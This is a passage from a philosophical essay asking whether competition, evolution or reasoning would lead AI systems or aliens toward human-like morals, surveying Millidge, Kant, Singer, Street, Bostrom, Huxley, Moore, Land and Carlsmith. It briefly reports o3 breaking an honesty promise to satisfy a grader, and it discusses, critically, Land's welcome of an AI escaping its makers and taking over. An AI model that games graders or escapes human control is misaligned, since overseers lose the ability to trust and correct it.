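Agreement between 60 societies is much weaker evidence about aliens than about people. People in all 60 societies also usually have ten fingers, but an intelligent octopus would have none. People in different societies share almost all their genes and a long common history, which is why Ruse and Wilson predicted that human cultures would converge. The result therefore fits both their theory and Curry's.

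The finding is somewhat more informative than a count of fingers, because Curry and colleagues used game theory to derive the list from problems that other species also face. But they tested only whether people approve of these behaviours, so a society could score perfectly and also believe in castes or human sacrifice. Approval of helping one's group also doesn't settle how to treat outsiders, so Choi and Bowles's warriors would satisfy most of the list.

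The way language models talk about morality gives us almost no evidence about whether other intelligences tend to develop human-like morals. The models have no human bodies or childhoods, yet they talk fluently about fairness and cruelty and condemn much the same things as people do. However, they learned to talk from human writing, so they would talk like this whether or not other intelligences tend to develop such morals. If Wilson's termites could write, a model trained on their writing would presumably defend castes and cannibalism just as fluently. Millidge himself says that language models understand human values so well because people wrote those values down and taught them to each generation.

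Moral talk also does not always guide behaviour. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise of honesty when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Better evidence would come from agents that evolved without any human text and had to develop their own rules. The robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved are a small step in this direction. They came to share food with their clones, but had nothing like a rule that they could consider breaking.

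### Millidge's conditions

Competition does not always produce recognisable values. In his December 2025 talk, Millidge listed the conditions he thought were necessary for it to do so, and he doubted that AI systems would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might be different for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | weaker agents can unite against a bully | one system may become far stronger than the others |
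| Gains from trade | agents have a reason to cooperate | systems with a single obsession have less to offer each other |
| Cheating is possible but preventable | many values exist to stop it | systems that read each other's minds may make it impossible |
| Memory and reputation | cheats lose future partners | systems may remember more, and for longer |
| Good communication | agents can negotiate | systems may be able to send each other their thoughts directly |
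| Limited computation | simple rules save effort | systems may calculate every case |

Better memory and communication should make AI systems more cooperative than people. Perfect mind-reading would also do this, but Millidge expects that many human values would then disappear, because agents that can't cheat don't need a conscience. He also thinks AI systems might merge with each other instead of trading, which theories about separate agents would not cover.

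Unequal power seems the most serious problem. Millidge notes that an agent can be stronger than any other and still far weaker than all of them together, which leaves room for coalitions. This may protect weaker AI systems that have something to contribute to a coalition, but it protects people only if they too have something to contribute. One reader pointed out that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

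The condition about computation concerns scruples most directly. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of game theory for agents that lack the computing power to work out every case. Ruse (1984) made a similar argument about people in *Evolution and Morality*. Someone who calculated the likely return on every favour would need a much more powerful brain and would waste a lot of time, so it is more efficient to believe that helping is simply right.

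Suppose cheating would gain an agent 1 unit in one deal out of every 20, and would be a mistake in the other 19. An agent that examines each deal and cheats only when it benefits would gain an average of 0.05 units more per deal than an agent that is always honest, minus whatever it uses up by thinking. The honest agent does better if thinking uses up 0.1 units per deal, but the calculating agent does better if it uses up only 0.01. Faster computers would therefore turn this sort of honesty from an advantage into a handicap, unless partners could tell the two agents apart.

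Another reader of Millidge's talk argued that saving effort can't explain a firm scruple, even in agents of modest intelligence. People constantly follow habits without thinking, but they drop them easily. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts and stops when it no longer needs them. An agent that was honest only to save effort would stop just as easily once it noticed a good opportunity to cheat. The reader argued that real friendship is different because evolution made people care about their friends for the friends' own sake.

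This objection seems right about rules that an agent adopts for itself. But evolution, which can't foresee every situation either, might still build in a rule so deeply that the individual can't easily drop it. Whether an AI's scruples would last therefore depends less on how fast it thinks than on whether it wants to be honest or merely finds honesty convenient.

### Which scruples would recur

Returning favours and keeping agreements with equals are the scruples most likely to appear elsewhere. They require only that agents meet repeatedly or hear about each other, and that each has something the other wants. Ruse and Wilson, despite their general scepticism, thought that human ideas of fairness probably came from reciprocity, which is not peculiar to humans. Wilson's termites have "war and trade among colonies", and traders need a way to make each other keep bargains. Restraint towards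 those who can fight back should be nearly as common, because fights are dangerous for both sides.

Loyalty to relatives should also be common, but it could take very unfamiliar forms. Exact copies of a program might readily delete themselves for each other's benefit. They might also think it shockingly selfish for a person to refuse to die when a twin would gain slightly more than the person lost.

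A belief in equality depends more on circumstances. Most adult humans are similar enough in strength that a few can overpower any one of them, so it is hard for one person to dominate a group for long. The strong would have less reason to treat the weak as equals in a species with castes, such as the termites Wilson imagined, which regard castes as sacred. The same would be true among AI systems that differ a millionfold in computing power.

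Sexual morality is even less likely to recur in a recognisable form, because it depends on how agents reproduce. A rule against incest is useful where inbreeding harms offspring, but a program that reproduces by copying itself has no use for one because it has no partners.

It is harder to say whether other evolved intelligences would care for the weak. According to the historian Piers Hale, Darwin traced truly unselfish feelings partly to the instincts of parents and children. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* describes a related view held by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg. Human children are helpless for so long that they need two bonded parents and help from other adults, and Wielenberg thinks this shaped human morality. The essay replies that some intelligent species might pass knowledge directly from parent to offspring and so need no long childhood. An AI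 system can likewise start with everything its predecessor knew.

Even among animals that do look after their young, care for other weak individuals is unreliable. Darwin reported crows that fed blind members of their flock, and a blind pelican so fat that its companions must have fed it. But he also knew that herds drive out wounded animals or gore them to death, which he called "almost the blackest fact in natural history". One possible explanation he mentioned is that an injured animal might attract predators to the rest. If that is right, selection could have produced both the herd's cruelty and the crows' kindness, and an intelligent species descended from such herd animals might consider it a duty to abandon the injured.

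## Could reasoning alone lead any intelligent agent to morality?

Even if natural selection made a species feel obliged to abandon its injured, an intelligent member of that species might reject the obligation on reflection. People have rejected customs that their ancestors considered sacred. Some philosophers think that any sufficiently intelligent being would reason its way to much the same morality. If so, an alien or a machine could arrive at moral constraints by reasoning, whatever its history.

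This hope usually combines three claims:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovered them would act on them.

Three claims are separate, though people often conflate them: that moral truths exist, that reasoning can discover them, and that an agent who knows them will act on them. There could be moral truths that reasoning could not reveal, just as nobody can now find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had. And an agent may know a moral truth without acting on it, as when a swindler knows that swindling is wrong and carries on.

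### Kant's law for every rational being

Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie is valid "not merely for human beings". He thought that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, and that a rule based on human nature would bind only creatures with that nature.

The rule "Don't cheat customers if you want them to come back" gives a trader who is leaving town tomorrow no reason to be honest. Kant's basic principle, the categorical imperative, still applies to him because it doesn't depend on what he wants. It forbids him to act in a way that he couldn't want everyone to act. For example, he may not borrow money on a false promise to repay it, because nobody would lend if everyone did that.

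According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant regarded moral requirements as principles of reason itself, not as truths that exist independently of rational agents. He therefore held that a fully rational agent would necessarily follow them. If he was right, discovering morality and being moved by it are not separate problems.

It is hard to show that reason includes such a principle. Kant argues from the idea that a rational will is autonomous, meaning that it makes the law that binds it. According to the encyclopedia, this seems to fall short for anyone who wants proof that moral requirements bind us. A values-free optimiser could agree that universal lying would be a disaster and still lie, because its own lie won't make everyone else lie.

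Kant was also describing how rational beings must act to be fully rational, and he knew that people often fail to act that way. An alien could fail in the same way and still be very good at building weapons.

### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer expected the standards of rational, social beings to tend towards impartiality, even in "some remote galaxy". He called reasoning "inherently expansionist". People who learned to count so that they could trade went on to prove theorems with no practical use, and Singer thought moral reasoning spreads beyond its original uses in a similar way.

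Moral reasoning starts when people have to justify their conduct to their group. "It benefits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons others can accept. Contact with foreigners then makes the group's customs look less inevitable. Singer retells a story from Herodotus in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to mention anything so horrible.

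Someone who has heard both answers may want a reason that doesn't depend on where a person grew up. Singer argued that only one principle meets this test, which is to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A man who must choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father should imagine living all five lives, one after another, and choose what he would then prefer. Singer also considered the rival principle that everyone should pursue their own interests. He argued that supporters who defend it because it makes everyone better off already accept equal consideration, while those who simply like it are expressing one more preference to weigh against the others.

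This argument depends on agents having to justify themselves to each other. It doesn't depend on moral truths that exist independently of living beings, since Singer rejected those at the time. Singer said he was discussing how a group might choose a morality, and he left for later the question of what it is rational for an individual to do. An agent strong enough to ignore everyone could recognise that its interests are one set among many and still serve only its own.

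Equal consideration might also lead to unfamiliar results. If sick termites of the kind Wilson imagined really want others to eat them, an impartial termite should do so.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution gives us a reason to doubt the first claim, that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. Philosophers who accept this claim are called realists. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the fact that many widespread human values are what we would expect selection to produce. For example, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, and that those who deliberately harm others deserve punishment.

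Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it, rather than complete moral beliefs. In her view, these tendencies strongly influenced what people later came to believe on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill a partner's children by another man, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

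A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. Street thinks that both possible answers fail.

If there is no relation between the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values and the moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck. A realist may answer that we can correct our values through reflection. Street replies that we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, so if most of those we started with were wrong, reflection would not reliably correct them.

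If there is a relation, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested something like this when he compared the human ability to respond to reasons with the giraffe's long neck. In Street's simpler explanation, feeling that one should return a favour works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, because it prompts a response that tended to help our ancestors leave more descendants. It would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct. It is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm an animal the way failing to notice a fire would. Street's explanation also covers the common tendency to treat outsiders worse, which few realists would want to explain by saying that outsiders really matter less.

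Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing matters. If she is right, Darwin's bees need not be making a mistake when they kill their brothers, and we have no reason to expect reflection to lead them to the same conclusions as us.

### How realists answer

Some realists say that moral facts are ordinary natural facts, perhaps about what makes creatures flourish, and that our ancestors could have evolved to notice them as they evolved to notice predators. Street answers that someone must still decide which natural facts are the moral ones. If the answer depends on our attitudes, the view is no longer realist. If it doesn't, the dilemma applies again to our beliefs about which facts are moral.

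Others try to explain why values that aid survival would also be correct. David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is generally good. Selection favours creatures that value survival, so their values would tend to be right even though perceiving moral truth played no part in their history. The explanation works only if we may assume that survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street has called into question.

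Cofnas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), discusses further replies. Andreas Mogensen distinguishes why a trait evolved from how it works in each person. Selection may have favoured people who believed they should return favours because the belief was useful, while each of them came to believe it by recognising that it was true. The match between usefulness and truth would then be a coincidence, but Mogensen thinks we can accept a surprising coincidence if we have evidence for it. William FitzPatrick objects that Street and her allies prefer their own speculative history of morality only because they have already rejected realism.

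These replies may be enough to let people keep their moral beliefs, but they give much less support to the idea that other intelligent species would share those beliefs. On Mogensen's account, an ability to perceive moral truth spread among humans because the resulting beliefs happened to be useful to them, and those beliefs might not be useful to lions.

### A belief that selection would not favour

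A moral realist who wants to predict what aliens would believe needs a moral belief that comes from general intelligence and not from human evolution. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who by then defended objective moral truth, claimed to have found one. They accepted that evolutionary explanations discredit much of everyday morality, but made an exception for universal benevolence, Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters as much as anyone else's.

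Natural selection should produce concern for oneself, relatives, partners and members of one's own small group. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to their critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out that impartial benevolence towards strangers normally reduces fitness. Yet they think leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions independently reached similar principles. They conclude that people probably discovered universal benevolence by reasoning, as they did higher mathematics. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

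The evidence that different traditions agree is weaker than it looks. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from the 2012 paper, Crisp (2025) notes that these traditions mostly base kindness on roles and reciprocity, which is very different from counting everyone equally. Crisp also argues that selection favours concern for oneself and one's relatives, not pure egoism, so egoism can escape the evolutionary objection too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that pursuing one's own interests at least usually helps one to reproduce.

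Crisp has nevertheless moved some way towards their view. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants readily sacrifice their own good for others. He now finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful ones. But he also thinks philosophers should suspend judgement about their own theories, because others who are just as able disagree. That disagreement is also evidence about aliens, because if intelligence reliably led to one morality, we might expect the ablest human reasoners, who have nearly identical brains, to have converged on it by now.

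In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) raises what may be the most damaging objection. Universal benevolence requires an agent to count everyone's good equally, but does not specify what is good for anyone. Selection easily explains why people think pain is bad, since creatures that didn't mind being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits our partiality towards our children, it should discredit this belief as well. An alien that accepted only beliefs that evolution does not discredit in this way would know that everyone's good matters equally, but not whether torture was bad for anybody.

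Cofnas doubts that universal benevolence passes the test. Street's explanations are only plausible stories about how a belief could have arisen. If such stories are enough to discredit everyday morality, a plausible cultural story should also discredit universal benevolence. It doesn't help much that the principle seems self-evident to careful thinkers, because Kant thought it was self-evident that masturbation is gravely immoral.

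### Rules that people designed

Reasoning might also have shaped human conscience by changing who left descendants. Cofnas discusses the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that dominant males ruled human bands until about 250,000 years ago, as they do among chimpanzees. Weaker males then united to overthrow them and made rules to stop any man from dominating the rest. They mocked, shunned, expelled or killed those who broke the rules. Over thousands of generations, these punishments favoured people who internalised the rules.

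Boehm's main evidence comes from nomadic foragers in the twentieth century, who insisted on political equality among men. In about half of their recorded executions, the victim was a man who had been intimidating the group. Cut marks on animal bones from the Middle East offer a further hint. Those from 400,000 years ago run in many directions, while those from 200,000 years ago look as if one person was sharing out the meat.

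Cofnas points out that this kind of selection was guided by people who had a particular sort of society in mind when they enforced the rules. If they had worked out some moral truths by reasoning and punished those who ignored them, their descendants would have evolved a conscience that fitted those truths. Cofnas calls this "realist social selection". Selection would have favoured moral beliefs because people recognised that they were true, which would avoid Street's dilemma.

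Cofnas argues that early humans probably didn't arrive at their rules by grasping moral truth. Men who hated being dominated and worried about going hungry would have made the same rules out of self-interest, and natural selection explains both motives. A realist would have to believe that the moral truth happened to match what these men already wanted. Many of the groups also gave women fewer rights and outsiders little or no moral standing. Cofnas doesn't think this is a serious problem for the realist, since early humans could have grasped the truth imperfectly. But it fits his own explanation better, because the rules best protected the people who made them.

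AI developers could likewise breed their own moral conclusions into later systems, whether or not those conclusions were true.

### Intelligence in the service of any goal

The best-known argument against relying on intelligence to produce morality is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph with intelligence on one and goals on the other. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

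Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and remain indifferent. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if beliefs can sometimes motivate on their own, an agent's desire to count sand might be stronger. There might even be moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to fully understand those facts.

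So Kant and Bostrom could both be right. Kant could call the sand-counter irrational, and Bostrom could agree that it fails some richer standard of reason, but it would still be able to outwit anyone who tried to protect the beach.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that no argument compels every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, so for any system that an argument persuades, someone could in principle build another that the same argument does not persuade.

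This is true of arithmetic as well, so it doesn't show that there are no moral truths. A machine could deny that 7 + 5 = 12, but it would soon miscount its supplies. Rejecting morality doesn't seem to damage an agent's thinking in the same way, since a sand-counter that is indifferent to suffering counts sand just as well. If it did, rationalists would have a strong reply to Yudkowsky. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that bad arithmetic would have endangered our ancestors, and that holding only true moral principles would have brought them no such advantage. They also distinguish having a reason to do something from having a desire that moves one to do it, so even if their case for universal benevolence succeeds, an intelligent agent could accept it without acting on it.

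### Possible minds and common minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while selection affects which become common. Bostrom himself expects an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and thinks one from a social species might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Minds that care only about sand are possible on the alien's planet too, but they would be rare because they would leave few descendants. Orthogonality is therefore compatible with the reasons for expecting cooperative species to share some of our scruples. It is also compatible with Land's prediction that only intelligence devoted to improving itself will survive, if we read that as a prediction about competition.

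Similarly, the possibility of a ruthless superintelligence doesn't show that competition would produce one. And if competition did leave only ruthless agents, that wouldn't show that intelligent agents can't be good.

An agent can also adopt a moral constraint through reasoning without discovering any moral truth. For example, a calculating agent might make itself honest to win its partners' trust. Bostrom adds that reasoning can lead an agent to drop a value if storing it uses more resources than the value is likely to be worth.

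Suppose all three of the rationalist's claims are nearly right. Agents play the donation game with strangers, and every agent works out that it ought to give. This moves 99% of them to give, while the other 1%, the keepers, understand the argument equally well but don't give. The average payoffs are then 1.97 for givers and 2.97 for keepers. If everyone has a base fitness of 1 and offspring resemble their parents, keepers are a majority after 15 generations, even though nobody has made a mistake about morality.

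Singer and de Lazari-Radek trust universal benevolence partly because selection would not have favoured it. For the same reason, an agent that acts on it is likely to do worse under selection than one that doesn't.

The competitive disadvantage for an agent that reasons its way to morality depends on what the moral truth requires. The agent can often postpone acting on an aim such as universal benevolence, but Kant's ban on lying applies from the start.

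## Does evolutionary success show that the winner is better?

If agents with scruples lose to agents without them, many people would call it a disaster, but some would call it progress. The New York Review of Books describes a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, *The Revolt Against Humanity*, about thinkers who expect the human era to end soon and don't regard this as a catastrophe. Their reasons differ, but one possible reason is that replacing us would show that our successors are better.

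### Spencer's idea of progress

People often trace this idea to Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest". In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed government help for people too weak to support themselves. Fieser quotes his remark that if such people die, "it is best they should die", but adds that Spencer wanted the state to stand aside, not to get rid of anyone. According to Philosophy Now's *Forgotten Philosophers Herbert Spencer*, Spencer also thought that stronger societies deserve to survive because they are better able to advance human progress.

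Spencer did not always write this way. *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, a sympathetic essay, quotes him as saying that the law is not the survival of the "better" or the "stronger", and that what people would call inferiority often helps a creature to survive. The essay gives the example of a society that executes redheads. People with other hair colours and redheads who dye their hair are fitter there, but we need not think them superior.

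In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer argued that conduct becomes more complex as organisms do, and that the most evolved conduct is peaceful and cooperative. He expected people to become so generous that they would take care to leave others some opportunities for generosity. He would therefore have had little reason to welcome an optimiser without values. But he assumed that evolution would keep favouring cooperation. If it stopped, anyone who judged conduct by how evolved it was would have to approve of whatever conduct evolved instead.

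### Huxley's lichens

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote that Spencer's sort of individualist would let a poor man starve rather than interfere with the survival of the fittest, and Spencer ended their friendship of some forty years. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley blamed much of the confusion about evolutionary success on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

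Huxley accepted that moral feelings probably evolved. But immoral feelings evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain how people came to be both kind and cruel, but it gives no new reason to prefer kindness.

Huxley also argued that moral progress means opposing the selective process. The ferocity and cunning of "the ape and tiger" helped our ancestors, but settled societies punish these qualities as defects. Morality aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley had some hope that if human intelligence could turn a relative of the wolf into a guardian of sheep, it could also do something about savage instincts in people.

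A writer in The Spectator objected that same month that evolution produces moral laws as much as it shapes the falcon's beak. Fieser makes a similar criticism. Chimpanzees compete fiercely but also share food and make up after fights, and 14-month-old infants will help someone reach an object without being taught to.

The critics are right that Huxley exaggerated when he called virtue the opposite, "in all respects", of what brings success in the struggle for existence. Cooperation often wins, and Huxley himself observed that wolves could not hunt in packs if they attacked each other during the chase. But their objection doesn't affect his point about the thief. If selection produced both generosity and theft, the fact that selection produced generosity can't make it better than theft.

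### Moore's objection

The philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Spencer in the chapter "Naturalistic Ethics" of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had argued that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, and then wrote as if he had shown that they are morally better. Moore replied that these are different claims, and that Spencer had left out the step from one to the other. He used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of treating "good" as if it simply meant some natural property, such as "more evolved" or "pleasant".

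If we define "better" as "more evolved", then "the more evolved agent is better" means only that the more evolved agent is more evolved, which is no reason to want it to win.

Fieser thinks Moore was too hard on Spencer, who may have meant only that good conduct always accompanies more evolved conduct, which would be a claim about the world rather than a definition of "good". Moore himself conceded that Spencer's main view was that conduct is good if it leads to more pleasure than pain, and that evolution is the best guide to achieving that balance.

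But if pleasure is what matters, the winner may still be worse. Moore pointed out that a small amount of intensely enjoyable life could contain more pleasure than a huge amount of life barely worth living. For example, a million people with 2,000 units of pleasure each have twice the total pleasure of a billion overworked uploads with one unit each. The uploads would still be the fitter type if they had multiplied faster.

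### What winning can show

Displacing another agent does not by itself show that an agent is better. That conclusion also requires that whatever helped the agent win made it better, which is true of some contests but not others. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, agents became better at arithmetic where the market fined mistakes and worse where it charged for length. Finding out which had happened required checking the agents' answers.

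Moore accepted that some weaker claims about evolution involve no fallacy. One is that evolution has been progress so far. This may be true, but we can only say so by judging the results by a standard other than evolution, and we can't assume that every change along the way was an improvement. Another is that more evolved things tend to be better, so that evolution can serve as a sign of value. To establish this, we would first have to know what is valuable. Moore most readily granted that studying evolution can help us find out what is possible and how to achieve it. For instance, someone who wants honest agents to exist in a thousand years has good reason to study what makes honesty spread.

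Even if evolution has brought progress so far, it may not continue to do so. Bostrom calls the belief that it will "the Panglossian view", after the absurdly optimistic Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. He points out that our own history is a biased sample. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the others and look back on billions of years of success. We would therefore see such a history whether success was likely or extremely lucky.

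A more modest claim is that a norm's long survival is some evidence that it works. The philosopher John Dewey took a related view in his 1898 reply to Huxley. As Fieser explains, Dewey thought that natural selection continues among moral values in a social environment, where values that don't suit the society die out.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often harmful norms also last. Suppose half of all new norms help the group and half harm it, and that 60% of the helpful ones last ten generations, compared with 20% of the harmful ones. Then 75% of the norms that last are helpful. But if the group punishes people for breaking any norm, so that 60% of both kinds last, a norm's age is no evidence that it helps the group. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as helpful ones.

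A norm may also benefit some people at the expense of others. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because it benefited slave owners, who had the power to maintain it. And a norm that worked in villages may not work among programs that copy themselves. Long survival is therefore a reason to find out what a norm does before abolishing it, but it can't show that the norm is just.

### Approval of the machines

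Nick Land applies a version of the older idea to AI. *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, by d’Ancona, quotes his 1994 line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The technology investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) finds much in common between Land's ideas and Musk's.

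Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist". He argues that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning through the killing of countless less fit creatures, and that whatever escapes this process degenerates. He imagines, and welcomes, an AI that breaks free of its makers and turns the solar system into computing machinery. When others object that this would end humanity, he answers that their objection expresses fear and is not an argument.

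That answer is fair if the question is whether AI will escape human control, since terrible things do happen. But the death of everyone alive is clearly relevant to whether we should welcome that escape.

Even if selection produced everything we value, it doesn't follow that selection is good or that more of it would produce more value. A woman whose grandparents met in a military hospital owes her existence to a war, but she can still oppose the next one. Selection also removes what it has produced, as when Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes for infection.

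Land also argues that a superior mind would solve any problem better, so creating superior minds should be our first priority. He adds that anyone who claims something matters more than thinking must rely on thinking to defend it. But we can rely on thinking without valuing it above everything else, as a mother does when she works out how to keep her children safe. A superior mind would also have to want to solve our problems, and one that cared only about improving itself might treat us as an obstacle.

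Bostrom argues against the idea that the fitter deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good. He doubts that many people would defend the idea openly, but suspects that some hold it in a vaguer form, as respect for the natural order.

If an admirer of AI answers that a superintelligence, unlike a germ, is intelligent, then they approve of the machine because of its intelligence, not its victory. They should therefore side with the more intelligent party even when it loses, and mourn the machines if a plague wiped them out.

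Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machine successors as such. He does fear the uninhabited society of his outsourcing scenario, however complex it might be. Corporations and states are more complex than people in some ways, yet we usually value them only for what they do for people, and we close them down without regret when they no longer benefit anyone. One could therefore consistently welcome successors for being happier and kinder than us, but not for winning, since they would be just as good if they had lost.

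### What a world of power maximisers might contain

Carlsmith considers it an open question what the winners' world would be like, even if the winners were power maximisers. Their world might contain nothing of value or a great deal of suffering, but he thinks people may be too quick to picture mindless goo. Power maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. If some of what we value comes with those abilities, competition might preserve it.

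| What might survive | Why it might come with power | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | perhaps any intelligent agent that models itself is conscious | other designs might do the same work without it |
| Knowledge | agents need it to build, trade and fight | they may drop whatever has no use |
| Pleasure | it may be part of getting what one wants | fear might motivate an agent as well |
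| Beauty | efficient designs can be elegant, as a gazelle is | missiles and factories are efficient too |
| Cooperation | allies can beat a lone rival | nobody needs to be kind to the weak |
| Variety | rivals keep adopting new strategies | they may all pursue the same end |

Knowledge seems the safest of these, because a power maximiser can hardly do without it. Pleasure and beauty seem much less safe. Bostrom asks whether the displays of future agents would be more like the song of a nightingale or the croak of a toad.

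Whether selection could favour agents without consciousness depends on whether an equally capable agent could exist without it. The fact that intelligence and consciousness have gone together so far doesn't settle this. Suppose one agent in a million has a design without consciousness, and therefore leaves 1% more copies per generation. Such agents would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which might not take long for software. But if consciousness is simply what happens when a sufficiently intelligent agent models itself, no such design exists, and selection can't favour it. Nobody knows whether such a design is possible.

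The outcome also depends on whether competition keeps rewarding intelligence. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that a superintelligence might release a simple, mindless blight in every galaxy it reached, if that used up resources fastest. Carlsmith replied that a blight might do badly against intelligent opponents or unfamiliar problems, though he agreed that unintelligent power maximisers were possible. Intelligence is thus most likely to last where there are capable rivals, but those rivals would also keep the power maximisers at war.

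Consciousness by itself would not make such a world good either, since its inhabitants might spend their lives in terror. Carlsmith compares the question to how people feel about wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. Another audience member wondered whether a world of power maximisers might contain valuable things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith said it might, but saw no particular reason to expect such things to arise by accident.

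The most hopeful view Carlsmith mentions comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who thought that evolution was leading towards union with God at an "Omega Point". Teilhard reasoned that no asteroid would wipe out humanity first, because God wants us to get there. If he was right, the eventual winner would be better, but only because God had arranged evolution that way.

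Carlsmith doesn't think people should simply let unlimited competition happen, because he finds it plausible that the result would be very bad. Even if a world of power maximisers had some value, it could be far worse than one people might otherwise have made.
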